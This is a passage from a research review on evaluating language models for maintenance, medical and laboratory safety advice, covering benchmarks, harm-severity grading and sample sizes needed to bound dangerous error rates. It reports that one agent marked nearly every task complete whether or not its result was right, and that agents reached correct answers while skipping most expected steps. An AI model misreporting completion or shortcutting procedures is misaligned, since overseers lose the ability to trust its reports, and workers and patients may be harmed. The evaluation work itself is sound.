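GPT-OSS 120B ranks first if models are compared only on how often they invent steps, with a rate of 2.2%, but it chose an inapplicable step 43.1% of the time. The truck test had a similar problem when the model chose from a list of real fault codes.

The averages also depend on the mix of test reports that the procedure doesn't cover. About half describe a symptom that the flowchart has no branch for, 30% name a specific fault, and 20% are unrelated questions, such as where to find the lockout procedures. GPT-OSS 120B chose an inapplicable step for 59.2% of the symptoms and 44.1% of the faults, but only 0.6% of the unrelated questions. Without the unrelated questions, its average would rise from 43.1% to about 54%.

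Gil de Avalle and colleagues think models tend to match a report to the procedure when the two share vocabulary. That is plausible, but such reports are also the most likely to partly answer the current question, and the team didn't vary wording separately from content.

The scores for recognising the end of a procedure, which run from 38.8% to 98.5%, may partly reflect phrasing. The scoring software counts a reply as naming a step if the two share at least 5% of their combined vocabulary, so one common word could be enough. The team chose 5% because it gave the best *F*₁, 0.924, at separating 8,610 covered operator reports from 1,399 uncovered ones, although a rule that matched every report to a step would have scored 0.925. At the end of a procedure, a correct reply must match no step, so a model that wrote "The procedure is complete and the machine can restart" might fail because of its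 wording. Phrasing affects the scores for the right next step less, because the reply only has to resemble the correct step more than any other.

### Why a check against the manual passes these errors

Suppose a filter looks up each suggested step in the flowchart and blocks any that isn't there. It would block the epoxy but let through the end stops, because step 3 is in the flowchart. For GPT-OSS 120B, a perfect filter would catch the 2.2% of replies with invented steps and let through the 43.1% with steps that don't apply.

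A stricter filter could allow only steps that directly follow the current one. This would stop a model from jumping across the flowchart, but the end stops would still pass because step 3 directly follows step 1. Catching that error requires checking whether the operator's report satisfies the condition on the branch. Gil de Avalle and colleagues recommend a separate check for this, and they warn against relying only on another generative model, which might be misled by the same shared words.

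The operator may not notice either, because the end stops are in the procedure. A simpler safeguard would be to show the operator the available branches and a "something else" option, and let ordinary software pick the next step.

### The turn after an error

After a model had invented or misapplied a step, it named the right step only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time for the next operator report that the procedure covered. Gil de Avalle and colleagues conclude that one mishandled report makes the model lose its place in the procedure.

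The fixed script could explain part of this. A model that responded to the crack report with advice about the end stops has already given step 3. When the operator then reports that the part is in place, the expected answer is still step 3, but the model may go on to a later step. A real operator would have reacted to the earlier advice, and the conversation would have changed.

The models also seem to resume the procedure correctly after an operator's report that it does not cover. Their accuracy on reports that the procedure does cover was higher after these inserted reports than before them, which the paper attributes to the longer conversation history. That increase would be unlikely if one error usually led to errors in the rest of the conversation.

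### How the mix of reports changes the ranking

A single accuracy figure for this benchmark would depend on how many reports are uncovered. If that share is *u*, overall accuracy is (1 − *u*) × the accuracy on covered reports + *u* × the rate of correct declining. (This leaves out the ends of procedures.)

| Model | No uncovered reports | 10% uncovered | 24% uncovered | 50% uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
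| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70% | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 66% | 60% | 49% |

GPT-OSS 120B is 6 points ahead of Nemotron 3 Super when the procedure covers every report, and 7 points behind when it covers half of them. The two models are level when about 24% of reports are not covered. Qwen3 30B looks as good as Nemotron on a test where every report is covered, although it is far worse at declining when one is not.

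The team inserted operator reports that the procedure didn't cover at 5% to 30% of the available points in each conversation. It had no logs from a real advisory system, so the benchmark can't show which column is closest to conditions in a factory. A company could estimate the share of such reports from its own maintenance records and apply it to the two separate rates.

Most of the bad advice can still come from reports that the procedure covers. If 10 of every 100 reports were uncovered, GPT-OSS 120B would give about 21 wrong answers on the 90 covered reports and between four and five on the other 10. Many of the 21 would presumably also be real steps given in the wrong situation, but the forced-mapping rate doesn't count them.

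### What the judge could and couldn't see

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge that sorted the replies to uncovered reports into the three outcomes. The team tested no Anthropic models, to avoid self-preference. Two doctoral students labelled 100 of the replies, with a kappa of 0.83 between them. The judge's kappa with their final labels was 0.79, and most disagreements were about whether a reply had chosen a step or declined.

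The paper estimates how far such mistakes by the judge could shift each model's forced-mapping rate. The largest shift is 8.7 points, for Qwen3 30B, and the models' ranking does not change. The paper calls this a worst case, but all ten shifts fit the same two error rates. At those rates, about 16% of the replies the judge labelled forced mappings would be correct refusals, and about 8% of those it labelled correct refusals would be forced mappings. Applying the same error rates to every model could hardly change their order. The judge in the truck test was more lenient with some systems than with others, and 100 replies across ten models are too few to rule out the same problem here.

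The judge also had less information than the students. It received a list of the flowchart's steps, but not the current step or the branches that the students saw, and its instructions described every report as off-procedure. It therefore could not determine that "the part is positioned right" answered the question.

### Making it easier to decline

The models' instructions conflicted. One rule required exactly one next step per turn, taken from the flowchart, but a later rule prohibited suggesting a step if the operator's report didn't correspond to any.

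The team therefore gave three of the models a new prompt that presented declining as an equal alternative to naming a step. The share of replies that named an inapplicable step fell from 25.6% to 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 22.1% to 11.6% for Nemotron 3 Super, and from 15.7% to 9.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three declined correctly 87% to 89% of the time. Roughly half of their original errors depended on the prompt, so the rates in the main table reflect the instructions as well as the model. These three were already the best at declining, so the effect on GPT-OSS 120B or Qwen3 30B could be quite different.

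The paper describes declining as the only objective in this test and says the prompt isn't suitable for a working system. But the printed prompt still asks for the next step when one applies, so a company could plausibly use it. The team reran only the uncovered reports, so the results don't show whether this prompt also made the models decline covered ones. Under the original prompt, the models almost never declined covered reports, and did so at most 0.5% of the time on the turn after a correct refusal.

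Gil de Avalle and colleagues treat the remaining 9% to 12% as a limit on what prompting can achieve. Three models and one alternative prompt aren't enough to establish a limit, and some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous reports like the one about the crack.

### Procedures that always have an answer

Other tests of procedures often omit cases the procedure does not cover. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that can call software tools, on 2,411 tasks from 12 business areas, including patient registration and aircraft inspection. An agent receives a written procedure and a case, calls simulated tools and returns a result. The main score is the share of tasks where the result matches the expected one.

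Claude 4 Opus had the best average, 72.4%, but it marked nearly every task as complete whether or not its result was right. The procedure should lead to the expected result in each task, so the score doesn't show what an agent would do if the procedure didn't fit the case.

A correct result doesn't show that the agent followed the procedure either. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran four newer open-weight models on most of the same procedures. On a business-verification procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. Across 12 procedures, such answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs, but only 0.2% to 0.3% when a server released the procedure one step at a time. In a separate comparison, rewriting the procedures with explicit tool names and thresholds raised DeepSeek V3.2's average from 61%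 to 83%, so scores depend heavily on how the procedure is written.

Schabert and Peters also found a bug in the warehouse inspection tools that makes an agent wrong in 41% of cases even if it follows the procedure perfectly. If the bug was already there when Nandi and colleagues ran their tests, such an agent would have scored about 59%, lower than the 69% their best agent scored.

A test that includes only real faults can't measure how often a model diagnoses a fault that isn't there. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 200 trouble reports about computer networks, 72 of which described a fault in a healthy network. The agents were nearly perfect when the report was accurate, but the worst of them diagnosed a fault in 24% of the healthy networks.

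### Newer models

The ten models in DiagFlowBench include no Claude models, no OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series or later, and no Google models from Gemini 3 or later. No one seems to have published DiagFlowBench results for newer models.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of computer tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask a question on the other, which has a small change such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. DiagFlowBench's conversations also come in pairs, so its team could add a similar score.

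On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for pairs, 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-OSS 120B, the only model in both benchmarks, scored 46.2%, about average.

Of the two leading models, Gemini was more accurate on tasks it should carry out (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus) but less accurate on tasks it should decline (65.4%, against 79.0%). By the formula used for the factory reports, Gemini would have the higher overall accuracy if fewer than about half of the tasks should be declined.

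Newer models weren't reliably better at declining tasks they shouldn't carry out. Between generations, the Claude models improved by 13 points and the Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at declining even as they got better at carrying out tasks.

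## Medical and laboratory advice graded for harm

DiagFlowBench counts every inapplicable step as one error, whether it would waste a minute of the operator's time or injure someone. Some medical researchers have graded errors by the harm they could do, and this can change which model or prompt looks best. Such grading is rare even in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

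### How a severity scale is built

To grade an error, an engineer can ask what the worst credible outcome is, how likely it is if someone acts on the error, and whether anyone would notice in time. For the oil filter procedure, the answers might look like this:

| Error | Worst credible outcome | Likely if the worker follows it? | Likely to be noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed valve left out | Oil under pressure injures the worker | Yes, if the pump has just been running | No, because nothing on the page looks wrong |
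| Torque of 52 N·m instead of 25 | The bowl cracks and leaks under pressure | Depends on the bowl's material | Only if the worker checks the manual |
| Wrong name for the filter | The worker fetches the wrong part | Possibly | Yes, when it doesn't fit |

Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, often scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. The product can obscure severity. An error that could kill, but is unlikely to and is easy to notice, might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate error scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team that prioritized by score would fix the moderate error first, so it is safer to publish severity separately.

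Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, adapted a scale from medical device assessment to grade errors in doctors' notes. It has five levels of harm. Harm to a single patient ranges from a minor injury with quick recovery to death or permanent incapacity, which counts as "major". The same outcome is graded one level higher if it affects several patients, so several deaths are "catastrophic". A maintenance procedure is usually written for repeated use, so many of its errors would also be graded one level higher.

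The likelihood bands run from below 1% to above 90%, and a grid combines each band with a level of harm. These percentages measure how often an error appears in the notes, so they don't show how often it would hurt a patient.

The scale doesn't account for how likely a reader is to notice an error, because the doctors graded each error as if nobody would correct it. That makes sense for comparing models, since the chance of noticing depends on the reader. But it probably understates the relative danger of omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements.

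### A hundred real consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines harm from treatment advice. It tested 31 models, most of them released in the previous year, on 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford Health Care for advice.

Eight language models suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, and physicians helped condense these suggestions into 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three doctors from a panel of 29 then rated each option without seeing each other's ratings. The panel included 23 specialists.

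One end of their nine-point scale is for appropriate actions that would cause harm if left out, the other is for actions that would cause harm if carried out, and the middle is for actions of uncertain benefit. For a simple urinary infection, for example, ordering a urine test is appropriate and prescribing opioids is harmful.

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it gets a lower grade. The published severe rates are therefore conservative. If each doctor independently recognised 80% of severe errors, all three would agree on only 51% of them.

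| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each measure | 11.8 | 8.7% |
| Worst model on each measure | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Always recommending reassurance only | 29 | About 29% |

(The percentages come from the paper's "number needed to harm", the average number of cases per case with a severe error.)

The worst models did more harm than a program that recommends no tests or treatment when harm is measured by the number of errors, but every model did better than that program when it is measured by the share of cases affected. The results differ because the worst models' errors were concentrated, averaging at least 1.8 severe errors per affected case. The share of cases is probably more useful to a patient.

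*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) gives NOHARM's highest rate as 24.6% among 20 models and four clinical tools. This figure appears to come from a later version of the benchmark with different models, so it isn't evidence that models have become more dangerous.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones, although the paper's abstract applies the 76.6% to errors in general. A model that never suggested anything false could still be dangerous under this scoring if it failed to recommend a critical test.

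The test's design partly explains why omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose options at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. The models' share is clearly higher, but adding dangerous options to the list would lower it for the same models.

The reassurance program leaves out every necessary test and treatment, so its 29 severe errors should include every possible severe omission. The two worst models made about 40 severe errors each, and at least 11 of each model's errors must then have been harmful recommendations. Harmful recommendations are therefore a substantial problem for some models, even though omissions account for most severe errors on average.

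### Precise models with incomplete advice

NOHARM includes a measure called restraint, which is the share of a model's appropriate and uncertain recommendations that were appropriate. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of any single model, at 69.3%, but it had the lowest completeness, recommending every highly appropriate action in only 28.2% of cases. Similarly, a filter procedure that said only "Shut off the pump" would be perfectly precise even though it left out the other steps.

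Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest leading model in the test, also had high restraint. Its completeness was the lowest of any non-OpenAI model, and its safety score was only average for that group. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best safety score.

Wu and colleagues found that models were safest when they were moderately restrained in making recommendations. A prompt that encouraged more recommendations made GPT-5 safer but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely, less safe. Similarly, the hospital guideline system described earlier made more major omissions when its prompt asked for the smallest sufficient set of sentences. Telling a model to be brief and avoid harm may therefore make the procedures it writes more dangerous.

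The safety score itself depends on how many small errors the evaluator treats as equal to a large one. The original weights are 1 for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one. If a case has *a* mild, *b* moderate and *c* severe errors, its score is

1 − min(25, *a* + 5*b* + 25*c*) / 25

Three mild and two moderate errors give a score of 1 − 13/25, or 48%. A single severe error reduces the score to zero, and further errors can't lower it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 69.5% therefore doesn't mean that 69.5% of cases were free of harm.

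The later version of NOHARM uses weights of 1, 8 and 24, although in a different overall score. With those weights, the formula above would give 21% for the example instead of 48%. Wu and colleagues found that small changes to the weights left the rankings fairly stable, but the weights still depend on a judgment about how many moderate harms equal a severe one.

### How closely safety follows accuracy

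Wu and colleagues compared the models' safety scores with their results on five existing tests. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Squaring these correlations shows that GPQA-Diamond results account for 37% of the variation in safety scores and LMArena results account for 41%.

A stronger general model is therefore likely to be safer, but there are many exceptions. The correlation may also be weaker among the top models, which are the ones most companies choose between.

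Safety did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, probably because leading models all do well on it and their scores differ little. A buyer could therefore learn little from these models' MedQA scores about how often they give harmful advice. The aviation exam scores in CAMB could have the same weakness, but nobody seems to have measured how they relate to harm.

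Ten general physicians also answered 30 of the cases, using ordinary search tools but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 points above theirs, and the weakest models scored about 19 points below them. None of the maintenance studies described so far has a comparable figure for technicians, so they can't show whether using a model with a given rate of dangerous errors would make the work more or less safe.

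Wu and colleagues had one model write the advice and up to two others revise it to reduce harm. The five best groups of three scored 8.0 points higher than the five best single models. Some of that gain could come from having many combinations to choose from, but groups of models from different companies also did better on average than groups built from one model.

### Errors in doctors' notes

Asgari and colleagues tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 configurations on 25 transcripts each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This category is broader than severe harm in NOHARM.

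| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The published rates for hallucinations and omissions have different denominators, because a hallucination appears in the note and an omission is a sentence missing from it. Counting both per note makes them comparable. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. However, there were so many more omissions that they made up 77% of all major errors.

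The hallucination rate of 1.47% is at the very bottom of the range that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives for medical summaries, which extends to 61.6%. But the notes averaged 0.82 major errors each when omissions are included, so a hospital that read only the hallucination rate would get a much better impression of them.

Major hallucinations were most common in the note's treatment plan. This section is also the most like a procedure, because it often gives instructions to colleagues or patients.

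The averages cover configurations that performed very differently. These four all used GPT-4, with 25 notes each:

| Configuration | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Extract facts first, then write | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed data fields with style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

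The third configuration is the best on major hallucinations alone, but the fourth is far ahead when major omissions are included, with two major errors against 11. Extracting facts first did worst here, as it did in the original Trane Technologies test. It produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study from 6% of the notes, so the 1.47% figure depends as much on which prompts the team tried as on GPT-4.

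The zero in the table is encouraging but may not hold for new consultations. The team revised its prompts after seeing earlier results, apparently on the same transcripts, and 25 notes are few. (The next section works out what a result of zero can establish.)

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations made fewer errors than published studies found in notes written by people. The result was less favourable in their own comparison, where clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the generated notes. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI and started from prompts used in its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

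### Hazards in the laboratory

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares multiple-choice questions with open ones about the same kind of danger. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In the open tasks, a model has to identify the hazards in a scenario or predict the result of an unsafe action. A model judge then checks which points from a reference list appear in the answer, but the benchmark doesn't grade severity.

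| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 86.55% |
| Predicting consequences | 85.85% |
| Identifying hazards | 67.85% |

The best score on hazard questions was almost 19 points below the best on multiple choice, but the best score on consequence questions was hardly lower, so having to write an answer instead of choosing one can't explain the whole gap. A more likely cause is that a consequence question already includes the unsafe action, while the model has to think of it to answer a hazard question. The Cessna test's questions about cautions gave the same kind of help.

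The two open tasks also have different reference lists, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. A hazard list can include items that a competent chemist would think too obvious to write down. The scoring counts only omissions, so it favours long answers, and harmful advice that the model adds has no effect on the score. Missing a tripping hazard also lowers the score as much as missing a toxic gas.

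These models date from late 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on all three tasks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2026. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on it, highlights a finding that retrieval-augmented generation can make models do worse on laboratory safety questions. Giving a model documents therefore does not guarantee that it will notice a hazard.

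### Where graders disagree about harm

Wu and colleagues report that the three doctors' ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of options. That is good agreement for a nine-point scale, but the figure covers only options classed as appropriate or inappropriate. Options that divided the doctors would often have been classed as uncertain and so left out. A two-point difference can also separate mild harm from severe harm.

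Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician decide disputed cases. This gives every error a single grade, but it makes the rate of major errors depend on one person's view of what would change a patient's treatment. Their main text gives no figure for how often the clinician had to decide.

Graders are likely to disagree when they picture different circumstances. One engineer may grade the omission of the bleed valve as if the pump had just stopped, and another as if it had stood overnight and lost its pressure. Both grades are reasonable, so the grading instructions need to state the equipment's condition and the worker's experience.

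Model judges seem poorly suited to grading harm. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser that found that model judges barely agreed with each other on absolute scores (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042), although each judge was consistent with itself. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of models to grade harm, which reduces the influence of any one judge but not the effect of mistakes the judges share.

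### From patients to pumps

These severity rates can't be applied directly to maintenance. A summary is supposed to leave things out, which is probably why 83% of the omissions in the doctors' notes were minor. Readers need much more of what is in a procedure, so a larger share of its omissions could be dangerous.

The order of steps also matters more in equipment procedures. Wu and colleagues treated a patient's tests and treatments as largely independent actions and let a model list them in any order. Under that scoring, a filter procedure that releases the pressure after removing the bowl, instead of before, would do well because it contains every necessary action.

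A drug that is right for one patient can harm another, and the effect of a maintenance error likewise depends on the equipment. Leaving out the bleed-valve step is harmless on a pump that holds no pressure. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) makes the same point about fault trees, where an error's position can matter as much as its type. An evaluator therefore can't assign the same severity to every missing step.

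Declining to answer also has different consequences in medicine and maintenance. In NOHARM, recommending nothing often left a patient without a critical test. If a maintenance model gives no procedure, the technician usually goes back to the manual, which may be the safest result; the danger comes from an incomplete procedure that looks complete.

A brief search found no study that grades generated maintenance, electrical, process-industry or nuclear procedures by severity. The nearest work measures something else:

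- *LLM4SFC* (2025) tests models that write control sequences for industrial machines. It flags a sequence as unsafe if it breaks structural rules, such as having exactly one starting step. A sequence could pass these checks and still open a valve at the wrong moment.
- *SafeLLM* (2024), a project on offshore wind turbines that is separate from the hospital system of the same name, compares text-similarity measures for checking repair advice.
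- Liu and colleagues offer a formula for risk in aerospace manufacturing. It multiplies a 32% chance of deviation by an 18% chance of failure and a criticality factor of one million, which gives 57,600 per hour. Taken literally, that is 16 failures a second. Their multiple-choice test contains no procedures to grade.

The industrial purchasing benchmark described earlier comes closer because its judge flags answers that contradict a safety requirement, but it doesn't distinguish minor violations from lethal ones.

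A maintenance team could use NOHARM's method more easily than its results. For each step and warning in a manual, engineers would rate the harm from leaving it out, doing it wrongly or doing it too early. They would have to rate injury and equipment damage separately, since NOHARM's doctors considered only harm to the patient. The team could reuse the ratings for every model it tested, but someone would still have to grade any harmful step that a model invented.

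## How many graded procedures it takes to bound the rate of dangerous errors

Once engineers have rated how harmful each error is, an evaluator can count only the dangerous ones, and that count can rank systems differently than accuracy does. Suppose two systems each write 10,000 maintenance procedures, none with more than one error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
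| Procedures with an error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors that are dangerous | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Procedures with a dangerous error | 50 (0.5%) | 10 (0.1%) |

System B makes twice as many errors but is the safer of the two, with a fifth as many dangerous ones.

A reviewer may still catch a dangerous error before anyone uses the procedure. The rate that matters to workers is therefore:

chance of an error × chance that the error is dangerous × chance that nobody catches it before use

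The last factor can reverse the ranking again. Suppose System A's dangerous errors are mostly wrong values, which reviewers catch 90% of the time by looking them up, while System B's are mostly missing steps, which they catch 10% of the time. Five of A's dangerous errors and nine of B's then reach a worker. Reviewers' overall catch rate wouldn't show this, because most of the errors it covers would be spelling mistakes and wrong part names.

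### What a test with no dangerous errors shows

Suppose a team grades *n* unrelated procedures and finds nothing dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If graders find no dangerous errors in *n* procedures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of procedures with such errors is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 procedures, the limit is about 3%. The true rate could be zero, but this result can't rule out a rate just under 3%.

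The next table applies the formula to the sizes of some tests described earlier. The limits are hypothetical because they assume that someone graded every output for danger and found none dangerous.

| Outputs | Where a test of this size appeared | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Questions about tools for an aircraft engine | 31% |
| 10 | Repeat runs of each Trane Technologies method | 26% |
| 25 | Doctors' notes per GPT-4 configuration | 11% |
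| 100 | Cessna answers scored by similarity | 3% |
| 202 | Open questions in CAMB | 1.5% |

Two of the medical results were actual zeros. The best GPT-4 configuration had no major omissions in 25 notes, so up to 11% of such notes could still have one. The hospital guideline system had none in 96 answers, so its upper limit is 3.1%.

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 procedures contain a dangerous error, graders would have to check about 3,000 procedures without finding one. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note, according to *For the record*. At that speed, one grader would need 225 hours to grade them all, and checking each step against a manual would probably take longer.

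The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system whose true rate of dangerous errors is exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 procedures without one only 5% of the time. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time.

If the graders find one dangerous error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 4,700 procedures to support the same claim. The team could instead correct the system and start again, but it would need new procedures, because passing the old ones would mainly show that the correction worked on the case that prompted it.

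Small tests are also poor at comparing systems. If a team graded 100 procedures from each of the two invented systems, it would find no dangerous errors in either set about 55% of the time. It would probably choose System A, which would have about five errors of any kind, compared with about ten for System B. To detect the difference in the rate of dangerous errors 80% of the time, the team would need to grade roughly 3,000 procedures from each system.

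Estimating the error rate and the share of errors that are dangerous separately can save experts' time, though it doesn't reduce the number of procedures needed. In 3,000 procedures, System A would make about 150 errors. If a cheaper check could reliably find them, engineers would only have to judge whether those 150 were dangerous. If none were, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors would be 3/150 of the 5% error rate, or 1 in 1,000 again.

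### When procedures are related or graders miss errors

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every procedure is a fresh trial. If the 3,000 procedures cover 100 machines, with 30 for each, a model that misunderstands one machine may get many of its procedures wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 within each machine, about what the DiagnosticIQ scores implied, the effective sample size is only about 440 and the limit rises to 0.7%. Spreading the same 3,000 procedures over 1,000 machines would bring it down to 0.14%. (The correlation for dangerous errors could be quite different from the one for errors in general, and nobody seems to have measured it for maintenance procedures.)

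In the extreme case, all the trials use one prompt, as in the Trane test. If a hundred answers contained no dangerous errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 3% for that prompt. For other tasks, those answers would count as a single trial, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 95%.

Graders who miss errors also raise the limit. If they catch a share *s* of the dangerous errors, the limit becomes about 3/(*sn*). If they catch 30%, 3,000 apparently clean procedures support only a limit of 1 in 300, and the team would need 10,000 to get back to 1 in 1,000. If the procedures also came from 100 machines, as above, the limit would be about 2.3%.

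The correction fails for any kind of error the graders never catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

A team that used all of these systems as graders couldn't safely correct for missed errors just by dividing by 0.93, because the catch rate for omissions like those seven could be close to zero. If it were, no number of clean procedures would establish a useful limit, so the team would have to measure the catch rate for omissions separately. It would also need to count false alarms, which Litvak didn't, because a reviewer that flagged every sentence would catch every inserted mistake.

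### Testing the most dangerous steps

A team can grade fewer procedures by concentrating on work that can injure someone. Suppose 5% of the jobs at a factory involve stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure or a charged circuit, and an error in any other job could not cause serious harm. To show that the overall rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 1,000, the team only has to show that the rate for stored-energy jobs is below 2%. That takes about 150 procedures with no dangerous errors, instead of 3,000.

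This saving depends entirely on the assumption that other jobs are harmless, so the team should test some of those as well. Say it finds 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 stored-energy procedures, or 2%, and none in 500 ordinary ones. Neither figure is the rate for the factory. To estimate that, the team multiplies each rate by the share of jobs it applies to:

field rate = 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × rate for ordinary jobs

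The stored-energy jobs contribute 0.1%. The ordinary jobs could contribute anywhere from 0 to 0.57%, because the upper limit for 500 clean procedures is 0.6%. The factory's rate is therefore between about 0.1% and 0.67%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 2%. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the ordinary jobs, so more testing of the stored-energy jobs would hardly reduce it.

The shares should reflect how often people do each job. A lockout procedure that a crew follows every morning exposes workers to its errors far more often than an overhaul procedure that the crew uses once every five years, although each is one document.

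Reweighting works only if the team picks procedures at random within each group. Engineers often collect cases that earlier versions of a model got wrong, or write prompts designed to mislead it. These cases help find faults, but nobody knows what share of real work they represent, so their failure rate can't be converted into an error rate for real use.

### A survey of workers who had seen errors

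Workplace data could in principle provide the rate of dangerous errors in actual use. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reported in October that 20% of workers surveyed had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-generated safety document. The survey was by TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

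Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports on a September 2026 TRADESAFE survey of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Near misses were the most common outcome, reported by 11%, followed by minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), damage to equipment or property (5%) and serious injuries (3%). These add up to 32%, so some people must have reported more than one outcome.

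The 20% is a share of workers, while an error rate would be a share of documents or jobs. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many AI-written documents each worker had encountered. If each document had the same independent chance of leading to an outcome the worker saw, that chance would have to be 4.4% to produce the survey's figure if every worker had used five documents, or 0.11% if every worker had used 200. Several people may also have witnessed the same accident.

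Tilo describes the question as being about adverse outcomes "linked to" such errors, but does not quote it or say whether everyone answered it. The other answers raise some doubt about what people were counting. Of the 399 respondents who knew how their workplace produced its safety documents, 51%, or about 203 people, said it used generative AI to help write them. But 36% said they had personally seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing hazard step. If that is 36% of the full sample, it is 185 people, nearly as many as said their workplace used AI. Some may have seen the documents elsewhere, and others may have guessed that a poor document came from AI.

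A worker would often find it hard to tell whether an error in a document caused an accident. The reported results also include no comparable figure for documents written by people, which contain errors too, so they can't show whether AI has made safety documents more dangerous.

The survey is still useful evidence that AI-written safety documents are in use and that workers find faults in them. New Brunswick's workplace safety regulator, which has no equipment to sell, has raised the same concern. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026), the regulator listed common errors in AI-written policies and told employers that using AI doesn't replace their duty of due diligence.

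### How often reviewers catch errors before use

Employers mostly rely on human review to keep dangerous errors from reaching workers. In the TRADESAFE survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, but only 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals said so. Frontline workers may not see a review done in an office, but this is a weaker explanation for the low figure among safety professionals, who would often do the reviewing.

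Roch's *Learning Audit Burden Indices and Measuring Semantic Drift Metrics* describes a pilot with the aircraft maker Bombardier in which technicians drafted lockout procedures with a language model, corrected them and sent them to an expert for review. The expert returned 45 of the 130 procedures (35%) for rework at least once.

Experts often changed the drafts even after a technician had edited them. Some of those changes may have concerned wording or company practice, and the count doesn't include any dangerous errors that the experts missed. Having a second expert check a random sample of the approved procedures would give a rough estimate of how many they missed.

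Roch also built an index that predicts how much reviewing a procedure will need from features such as its structure and safety constraints. When given one procedure that the expert had returned and one that the expert hadn't, the index scored the returned one higher about 88% of the time. The index could help a department plan its work, but using it to decide which procedures need only a quick look would be risky, because a procedure that leaves out an isolation step may look simpler than the complete version and get a lower score. Roch intends the index for prioritising and monitoring reviews, not for approving procedures automatically.

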